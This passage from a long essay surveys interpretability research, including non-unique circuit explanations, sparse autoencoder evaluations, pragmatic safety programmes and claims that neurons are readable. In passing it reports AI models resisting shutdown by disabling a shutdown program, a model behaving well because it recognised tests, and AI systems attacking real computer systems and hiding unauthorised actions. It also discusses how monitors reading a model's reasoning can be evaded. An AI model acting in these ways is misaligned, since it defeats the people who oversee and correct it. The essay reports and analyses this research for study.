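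*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, investigates how often this can happen. In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data allow only one value for each of its parameters. Méloux and colleagues ask whether, similarly, only one explanation of a given behaviour can pass the field's tests.

Their main example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answer 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either check succeeds.

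| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hand-worked network that calculates the distance between two numbers computes XOR when its inputs are 0s and 1s. Its hidden neurons match the "only the first" and "only the second" columns exactly. They can't be computing "at least one", because both neurons are 0 for the inputs 0, 0 and for 1, 1, while "at least one" is false for 0, 0 and true for 1, 1. So looking at internal activity can rule out an algorithm, at least in a network this small.

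Méloux and colleagues used a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and tried two common research strategies. In one, researchers first look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its neurons' activity, for a total of 45,543.

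A single neuron can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which levels of activity count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. If everything above 0.5 counts as 1, the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1. If only activity above 1.5 counts as 1, the same neuron computes whether both inputs are 1.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry it out. Researchers test a match by changing a value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network and checking whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

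As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks trained on up to four tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging, since real models learn many tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

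### Whether the rival explanations are really rivals

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence from five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the words in the sequence were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The researchers' tests can detect different mechanisms, since they did so in small networks trained to follow two different rules.

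Several sufficient groups of neurons may also belong to a single explanation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked models two-step questions, such as one about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. He copied the activity of 12 chosen neurons from a run on the simpler question of which country that is into the run on the two-step question. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model favour the intermediate answer ("France") over the right one ("Paris"). Copying random neurons' activity never had this effect. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to produce the effect.

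The neurons' effects roughly added up in those 17 cases, so a single explanation covers all the subsets. Each neuron pushes the model some way towards "France", and the answer changes once the total push is large enough. The XOR results are more troubling because the interpretations conflict over what the same network is calculating.

The most serious evidence from a real language model comes from *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices that analysts have to make, such as how to switch off part of the network, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and fixed rules turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator.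 Two analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement credited the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common credited it to late layers.

Mahale's circuits also behaved differently from one another, so he rejects the idea that they are one mechanism in different forms. This doesn't contradict Makou and colleagues, who kept the method fixed and varied the inputs. Some of the disagreement Mahale found probably arises because the analyses measured different things. The figure fell to 59% when they all used the same measure of success, and to 27% when he instead compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statements. Randomly chosen circuits did worse on a similar comparison, so the method finds something real, though two auditors could still easily reach opposite conclusions. The study covered one small model and one task.

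Some researchers reply that explanations needn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe how Makelov and colleagues objected that one method can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues answered partly that the method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. Both groups were doing mechanistic interpretability, but Makelov and colleagues wanted a true account of the mechanism, while Wu and colleagues wanted a useful one.

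In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and no level is the only real one. Which level matters most depends largely on what the researchers want to do. This is a good reason not to worry when a larger autoencoder finds finer components than a smaller one. But it doesn't resolve the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues held the goal and the type of simplification fixed and still found conflicting explanations.

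Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that each successful network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour. They argue that it would be a miracle for an explanation to keep predicting the network's internal activity correctly without being roughly true. But this argument can't show which of several incompatible explanations is true when all of them predict equally well. Requiring explanations to be hard to vary doesn't guarantee that only one will qualify either, since two very different explanations could both be impossible to improve by small changes.

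### What the narrower definition settles

Someone who accepts the four conditions knows to explain the network itself and to look for real causes inside it. A bank's reasons for thinking a refusal fair therefore don't compete with a mechanistic explanation, and neither does a fact about melanoma that a network helped scientists discover. Requiring real causes also removes much of the confusion Lipton found, because a saliency map or a commentary trained to please its readers no longer counts as the same kind of achievement as a traced mechanism.

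Mechanistic interpretability leaves open how much detail an explanation should give. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of large components with circuits made of single neurons. The large components recur from one example of a task to the next but aren't specific to the task, while the neurons are specific to it but don't recur consistently. A researcher who wants both properties can't get them just by choosing one of these levels.

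The result of testing a circuit can depend as much on the test as on the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, rather than only the chosen connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed important for questions about capital cities, because setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. But replacing their values with those from other questions about capitals changed almost nothing. The model's preference depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

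The conditions also don't specify a reader. Following the European Union's AI Act, Mahale wrote one kind of statement about which layers matter, for the people who oversee a system, and another about which part of the input matters, for a person affected by a decision. When the statements were in their simplest versions, two analyses disagreed 57% of the time about the overseer's statement and 40% of the time about the affected person's. The gap is partly because there were three possible statements for the overseer and only two for the affected person. Still, a regulator checking whether a method was stable enough to rely on would first have to decide whose statement to test.

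## Measuring progress by understanding or by results on tasks

Researchers who want different things from interpretability will also disagree about whether the field is advancing. Those who want a true account of a network's mechanisms can measure how much of the network their account covers, while those who want to catch dangerous models can count how many they catch. A method may do well by one measure and badly by the other, so a team with limited time has to decide which measure to rely on. Google DeepMind's interpretability team faced this choice with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a few components that people may be able to label.

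### The scores that kept improving

A sparse autoencoder is easier to read if few of its components are active at once, but it then tends to copy the original activity less exactly. Suppose the activity at one layer is 5, 2 and 1. With one active component, an autoencoder might produce 5, 1 and 0, for a total squared error of 2. With two, it might produce 5, 2 and 0.5, for a total of 0.25. Researchers usually count a new design as better if it lowers this *reconstruction error* without activating more components.

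DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and found designs that did better on this trade-off. Looking back, Nanda and colleagues write that they learned little from it because they couldn't interpret the scores. An error of zero was unrealistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. In the example, the remaining 0.25 comes entirely from the third number, which might be harmless noise or the only sign that the model has recognised a lie.

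Researchers can also put the autoencoder's imperfect copy back into the model and measure how much the model's *loss*, the usual penalty for bad text predictions, increases. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.5 with the copy, and reaches 12 if researchers replace the layer's activity with zeros. By one common calculation, the copy has "recovered" 95% of the loss, because it removes 9.5 of the 10 points that the zeros added. But a loss of 2.5 might be typical of a far weaker model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, replied that this conversion is difficult and that researchers didn't know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

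Counting the components that people can label can also give a misleading measure of understanding. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, describe how an autoencoder could score well without explaining much. For example, 96,000 of its 100,000 components might each respond to one particular pair of words, which makes them easy to label, while the other 4,000 make no sense to anyone but account for nearly all of the reconstructed activity. The average component would look very interpretable. The researchers recommend giving more weight to components that are active more often, which would lower this autoencoder's score.

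### A test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues wanted a test that would matter to someone with no interest in interpretability, so they chose detecting harmful intent in messages to a chatbot. They reasoned that if autoencoders find a model's real concepts, a detector that uses only a few of them should not rely on accidental patterns in its training examples and should keep working on new kinds of messages.

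They compared these detectors with a *linear probe*, a linear model whose inputs are the numbers in a layer's activity. It learns from labelled examples, without anyone needing to know what the numbers mean. The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 messages, using the activity of Gemma 2, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, and then tested both on 3,850 messages from other sources. Some of these were harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

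The score was the chance that a detector would rate a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of message and 0.999 on new ones. A single autoencoder component couldn't separate the training examples well. About 20 components together handled familiar messages well but did clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

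The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's copy of the activity. These scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activity for familiar kinds of message, but 0.048 lower for new ones. The copy seemed to leave out something that helps to recognise harm in unfamiliar messages, and the reconstruction error had not revealed this.

These results are good evidence that the autoencoder was the worse tool for this job, but weaker evidence that it gave a bad account of the model. Smith and colleagues say that the autoencoder may have missed the model's concept of harmful intent, or that the model may not have one simple concept of it. In the second case, even a perfect autoencoder could not represent it with a short list of components. They say they became less sure whether an ideal autoencoder should have performed best.

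The autoencoder had also helped to prepare the data. One of the components that best separated harmful from harmless messages responded to question marks. Only the harmless messages included questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for punctuation. The team removed such clues. Removing them presumably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores understate what the autoencoder contributed.

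But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could reveal similar flaws in data. Their companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong simple method for comparison.

DeepMind's team put less effort into autoencoders after these results and other groups' disappointing attempts to use them to control models or make models forget information. Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Other companies still use them for discovery. OpenAI compared 35 pairs of good and bad answers from a misbehaving model and found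 the components that differed most included ones labelled "outrage" and "fraudulent". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called autoencoders a valuable tool.

### A larger goal and a proxy for it

In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues turned what they had learned into a general programme. They ultimately want artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well for the world. That aim is too vague to guide a research project, so they tell researchers to pick a "North Star", a narrower goal that would clearly help. One example is being able to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems.

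Nobody can test this directly because those systems don't exist yet, so researchers choose a *proxy task* they can attempt on today's models. For hidden goals, one person could train a model to have a secret goal and ask colleagues who haven't been told the goal to find it. Nanda and colleagues judge a proxy task by whether success would make researchers think they had got closer to the North Star. Lower reconstruction error fails this test because the team can't name a North Star that it tracks.

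Researchers should also try the simplest methods first, as the team did when it investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being switched off. The model was working through maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the program that would shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, although its behaviour might look like an instinct for self-preservation. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They had explained the behaviour without looking inside the network. The explanation may not hold for every model, though, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

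The programme lets researchers explore freely for a set time, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that confirms what they think they have found. The confirmation shouldn't depend only on the field's own concepts. For example, if researchers claim that part of a model represents the idea of being tested, correctly predicting how the model will behave when they interfere with that part is stronger evidence than a convincing label.

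Nanda and colleagues hold work on toy networks and small models such as GPT-2 small to a higher standard, since its findings may not apply to the most advanced models. This is sensible if the goal is a safety tool, but studying small networks has also exposed problems with the field's methods. For example, researchers found that incompatible explanations of the same XOR network can pass the same tests, and they could discover this only because the network was small enough to search thoroughly.

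### A model that recognised its tests

The programme's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly suppressed this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

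This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to replace interpretability with reliability. Reliability depends on the conditions, and here being tested was one of them. Testers can find out whether a diagnostic program fails in a new hospital by trying it there. But more tests that Sonnet recognised would only have produced more good behaviour, and 10,000 of them could have given the same 0% as 100. Testers could try to make the tests more realistic, but Nanda and colleagues note that models can detect text written by another language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to write tests.

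The 8% figure isn't Sonnet's true rate of misbehaviour either. The team only partly suppressed Sonnet's recognition that it was being tested, and Nanda and colleagues consider today's tests highly contrived. The intervention might also have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but call it an important possibility to check. One check would be to interfere equally strongly with something unrelated to testing and see whether misbehaviour also rises.

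It is also hard to tell whether a model has stopped recognising tests. Several interventions that Lindsey's team tried stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it attempt blackmail in a scenario designed to tempt it. A model that doesn't mention tests may still recognise them. The team also couldn't just choose the intervention that produced the most misbehaviour, because the resulting rate would then partly reflect that choice.

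Nanda and colleagues conclude that the researchers' understanding of the model, though far from complete, was enough to show that nobody should trust the 0%. Someone who wanted to certify that Sonnet was safe would need to understand much more, including what the intervention changed and whether the model had other ways of recognising a test.

The audit also didn't begin as the programme recommends. According to Nanda and colleagues, it started when the researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The programme's best example therefore supports checking results on tasks more than choosing the task in advance.

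### Whether anyone acts on the result

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, proposes a criterion that doesn't depend on AGI. Interpretability research is *actionable* if its insights lead people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. A finding that helps only other interpretability researchers wouldn't qualify.

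Orgad and colleagues judge research on two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely it specifies what to do, and *validation* is how much evidence there is that doing it helps. Suppose researchers find neurons in a bank's model that respond to harbour postcodes. If they write only that this "could inform work on fairness", the result is neither concrete nor validated. The advice "delete the postcode and retrain the model" is concrete. It is also validated if the bank follows it and wrongful refusals in the affected group fall from 20% to 12% with no increase in defaults.

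A real example from robotics does well on both dimensions. Agia and colleagues estimated which training demonstrations harmed a robot's performance, and got the best results of any method so far using 33% of the original data.

The evidence that most research falls short is mixed. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% were called insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This figure is hard to interpret because the rest of the field may do worse, since people who submit to such a workshop presumably try to be practical, but one reviewer was enough for a paper to be counted. Orgad and colleagues also cite Mosbach and colleagues' finding that interpretability papers influence other researchers mostly through ideas. Researchers who cite these papers usually don't credit them with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. In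 a comparison by Wu and colleagues, written instructions and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

A paper that influences others through its ideas can still lead to action later. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described certain layers of language models as a memory in which patterns in the text call up stored information. They recommended no specific action, but their work helped others develop ways to edit what a model has learned. A reviewer scoring the paper when it came out would have given it low marks on both dimensions. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge this and call such exploratory work imperative for the field.

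An action can also succeed when the insight behind it is wrong. Deleting the postcode might reduce wrongful refusals even if the researchers had misunderstood what the neurons did. To show that the improvement depended on the insight, they would have to compare the result with what the bank would have done without that insight, perhaps by asking a second team to fix the same model using only its decisions. Orgad and colleagues' definition implies this comparison because it requires that people would otherwise have decided differently.

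### Anthropic's reasons for changing course

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar turn towards near-term safety work, and Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency.

The first is that people may become less able to monitor models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This affects DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first. In 2025, researchers studying Gemini's resistance to shutdown could learn what they needed by reading the model's reasoning. If later models write out less of their reasoning, reading it will fail more often, and researchers will have to look inside the model instead.

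The other reason is misbehaviour outside the laboratory. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Somebody then has to investigate what the model was "thinking" and explain it to the public. Anthropic admits in its assessment of such incidents that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going beyond the permitted targets.

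This motive differs from DeepMind's. Nanda and colleagues mainly argued that complete understanding was far off and that other work would do more good. Lindsey also argues that people need some kinds of understanding sooner than expected. Neither team has given up basic science entirely, and Lindsey's is still studying how models think and generalise.

### Two scoreboards

Interpretability research can be judged by whether researchers have learned something true about how a model works, or by whether they have improved a result that somebody wanted. Nanda and colleagues hope to do well on both measures. One objection to the pragmatic programme is that the second measure will gradually replace the first, because a rise from 80% to 85% is much easier to show to a manager or a reviewer than a gain in understanding.

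The competition would also be unequal. A team that studies a model's internals has to pay for special tools and learn how the model is built, while a rival can simply write better instructions. If both compete on the same task, the team with the simple method may win every year, even if the other team is slowly learning something that nobody could discover from outside the model. Only research that already beats simple methods would then survive.

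A recent technique shows how progress measured by understanding can differ from progress measured by results on tasks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. AI agents also did better with the technique than without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave.

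These are good results on tasks, but the descriptions come from a language model that is hard to understand, and its training doesn't explicitly reward it for describing the activity faithfully. The model could write something plausible that isn't in the activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. A monitor that used the descriptions without such checks might catch many dangerous actions and still give false reasons for them.

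Nanda and colleagues' best reply is that a proxy task can measure understanding. Anthropic ran a game in which one team trained a model with a hidden flaw and four other teams investigated it. After some open-ended work, the investigators learned of one of the 52 odd behaviours the model had acquired and had to explain its root cause. A team can't do well at this just by making the model behave better. For other projects, the task may be to make a risky prediction from a proposed explanation and test it.

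This answers much of the objection, but the programme still favours some kinds of understanding over others. Nanda and colleagues think that insights into today's models are mostly useful as evidence about which methods work, and they value the content of an insight only if it matters for safety. A discovery about how a network represents grammar could pass a strict test of understanding and still be of little use to the programme.

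#### When a proxy stops working

Nanda and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, according to which a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. Their example is a lie detector that works only when a model writes down that it is going to lie. If the model does this for 190 of the 200 lies in a test, the detector can catch 95% of them, but it may catch none from a model that lies without writing down its plans.

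Even the game with the hidden flaw had a weakness of this kind. The investigators received part of the model's training data, and a small fraction of the documents in it were obviously suspicious. Nanda and colleagues point out that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents, and such a search might not help with a model whose flaw arose by accident.

They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the North Star, and to replace it if it does. It is unclear how anyone would notice a divergence in time, because the North Star usually concerns models that don't exist yet. Anthropic's original tests of Sonnet were a proxy for good behaviour in real use, and the company became suspicious when the rate fell to 0%. If it had fallen only from 8% to 5%, people might well have taken this for progress.

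Measures of understanding can mislead researchers too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed related to the emotions in the photographs, because the scientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If scientists test 10,000 places, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem to respond even if nothing is happening. Similarly, autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

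Nanda and colleagues are therefore right that researchers need objective checks, but performance on useful tasks isn't the only kind. The salmon paper recommends testing an explanation against explicit alternatives. Researchers could also apply their method to an untrained network and reject the method if its explanations look as good as those it gives for a trained one. This would test understanding even if nobody used the result.

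### Work that may pay off late

One reader, commenting on the pragmatic programme, asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The reader expects this way of thinking to steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true. They want some researchers to follow their curiosity, though their own team disagrees about how many. But they suspect that too many already do, because researchers enjoy such work most. They also admit that it is hard to tell how many people are really working on ambitious reverse engineering. Newton and Darwin aren't a fair sample, since historians rarely write about people who followed their curiosity for ten years and found nothing.

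Nanda and colleagues think powerful AI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that they prefer work that would be useful by then. They would still want regular feedback if they had 20 years, because they think long projects usually consist of shorter steps. A theory that is useless until it is nearly complete would be an exception, and they would probably abandon it.

The most practical argument for ambitious reverse engineering is that it might rule out failures that testing can miss. Amodei observes that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into revealing dangerous information, and that developers can discover each one only in practice. If they could look inside the model, they might block all of them systematically. Testing can't easily provide this assurance. If a model passes 1,000 random tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%,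 or 3,000 failures per million conversations. People who want to trick the model won't choose their messages at random, so the real danger could be greater.

Partial understanding of a model may not guarantee how it will behave. Nanda and colleagues think networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They say researchers' successes have come from studying the clear part. That may be enough to explain why a model usually refuses a dangerous request, but a trick that gets past the refusal could depend on the messy part. Someone who needs a guarantee therefore has more reason to seek a fuller understanding than someone investigating a particular incident.

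Nanda and colleagues doubt that anyone will get such a guarantee soon. One obstacle is that when researchers switch off part of a network to find out what it does, other parts may take over some of its work, making that part look less important than it was. Another is that autoencoders still leave large errors, with no sign that these will disappear.

The errors, however, are evidence against autoencoders, not necessarily against reverse engineering in general. Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, and he thinks the field adopted autoencoders because it misread some early evidence. If he is right, their poor results are weak evidence of how far the ambitious approach could go. Supporters of neurons have also begun to use tasks as evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons could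 detect harmful text and help auditors.

### Whether this is Krishnan's proposal

Krishnan wanted people to name the ends that interpretability serves and to consider other ways of reaching them. The pragmatic programme does both. Nanda and colleagues begin with a goal, compare every method that might achieve it, and are willing to use one that doesn't involve a model's internals. They say that their new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter. They used to want research that both studied a model's internals and aimed at understanding, but now either is enough. The Sonnet audit counts as work on internals mainly for control, and the study of Gemini's resistance to shutdown counts as work on understanding without internals.

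But understanding is still one of their goals. In the Gemini study, the researchers already knew that the model sometimes disabled the shutdown program. They wanted to know whether it was confused or was really trying to avoid being switched off, and they couldn't have learned this by counting how often it disabled the program. They wanted the explanation itself, so they couldn't have replaced it with another means to the same end. Krishnan asked people to restate their debates in terms of other goals only "where possible", and it may not be possible here.

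The answer also differs between the parts of Anthropic's new work. Krishnan's proposal suits monitors well, because the company can measure how many dangerous actions each one catches and how often it raises a false alarm, then choose the best one. It suits incident investigations less well, because their purpose is to find out why something happened. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause of the misconduct in its cybersecurity incidents, but it found that biased reasoning had decreased in its later models and suspects that changes in training were responsible. That may be enough for a customer who only wants a safer model, but an investigator who has to say whether the problem could return would still want to know the cause.

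## A worked case: the 2026 claim that most neurons can be understood

In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in modern networks. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher called the essay a "major moment in scientific history", and that people in the industry hope it will help explain why AI agents sometimes go rogue. Cammarata describes it more modestly, as informal research and a working hypothesis. The essay gives several very high percentages, and other researchers, some of them critics, soon published their own figures. Most of these numbers measure different things.

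### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it seems to have several unrelated functions. The famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, and neurons in language models seemed just as hard. In 2023 Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

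The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts because those concepts rarely appear together. If four neurons have to represent six concepts, each concept could have its own pair, with neurons 1 and 2 for cats, 1 and 3 for cars, 1 and 4 for trumpets, and the other three pairs for other concepts. Neuron 1 would then respond to cats, cars and trumpets, but a later layer could still recognise a cat by checking that neurons 1 and 2 were both active. The code fails when concepts appear together. A cat alongside the concept that uses neurons 3 and 4 would activate all four neurons, and so would a car alongside the concept that uses 2 and 4, so a later layer couldn't tell the two cases apart.

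If networks work like this, asking what neuron 1 means is pointless, because the network could have assigned the pairs in many equally good ways. Researchers would first have to untangle the network, which they hoped sparse autoencoders would do.

The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers observe polysemanticity, whereas superposition is a hypothesis. A neuron can also look polysemantic because nobody has noticed what its inputs have in common, or because the network has learned badly. Cammarata thinks both happened in InceptionV1.

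### A second look at the image model

Researchers often study a neuron in an image model by having a program create a picture that activates it as strongly as possible. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade report on the essay, explains that earlier programs added whiskers and fur to these pictures whether or not the neuron had anything to do with animals, because the training photographs included many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team made the program create pictures that activate the neuron more like real photographs do. They also examined both of the neuron's *poles*, the inputs that raise and lower its activity the most.

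They concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces push its activation in the opposite direction. "V shapes" is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it also covers things that are neither.

Cammarata also rejects the original example of superposition, which he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A signal for cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. He now says that nothing recovers it and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second example. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons respond to any symmetrical object that faces the camera, which includes many cars.

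The 99 to 100% figure comes from a version of the network with a better architecture but the same size and training data. Cammarata gives it as the share of neurons in the last layer that are easily interpretable, and Leiphone describes it as the share for which the new methods found a fairly clear explanation. The late layers are still messy when Cammarata retrains the original architecture, so the figure doesn't mean that the old network was as readable all along.

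Finding a clear explanation is an easy test to pass, since people are good at seeing themes in pictures. If judges also found clear explanations for 60% of the pictures from an untrained network, without knowing which pictures those were, 99% would mean much less. The test also covers only what activates a neuron. Someone could recognise a theme for every neuron in the last layer and still not know why the network mistook a wolf for a husky.

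The strongest evidence against superposition comes from an experiment that could easily have supported it. Leiphone reports that Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If superposition were right, the ten neurons should have each responded to a mix of unrelated things. Instead, all ten were readable but detected broader features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had detected curves at particular angles.

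This result is less decisive than it seems, because curves and circles appear in almost every photograph. A code like the one with four neurons works only for concepts that seldom occur together, so it would be of little use for curves. A rarer concept, such as trumpets, would be a better test. However, Cammarata reports the same pattern for cars. He trained networks that differed in size by a factor of up to 300, and the small ones had one neuron for many kinds of car where the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

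### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He says that models with up to trillions of parameters give similar results.

A neuron often develops other functions from its main one. Cammarata calls this process *recursive generalization*. One neuron detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" during training, and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In Leiphone's example, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli.

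Each step is reasonable, but an imaginative person can connect almost any two things in a few steps. Rapeseed and broccoli, for example, could also be linked because they belong to the same genus. Cammarata replies that he has watched the offshoots form as neurons grow during training. Researchers could test this more strictly by predicting where a half-trained neuron will branch next and comparing their accuracy with that of people who guess from general associations.

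The percentages also depend on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and reports that in small samples where he considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it. The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 doesn't measure progress, since the models, tools and scoring rules all changed.

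### Sparse, concisely describable and predictable

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, put the claim in a more measurable form in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small networks called experts.

They use *sparse* to mean that the model can do without most of its neurons' activity at any moment. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 in each layer. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

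A small rise in loss may be more serious than it sounds, as with the autoencoders that Bushnaq criticised. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable. A 2.9% rise would add 0.058, nearly a fifth of the 0.3 that better training could remove.

The share also depends on which neurons researchers count. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the Goodfire test left alone a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the test keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. If researchers rank all the neurons together, 12% are enough for the same loss.

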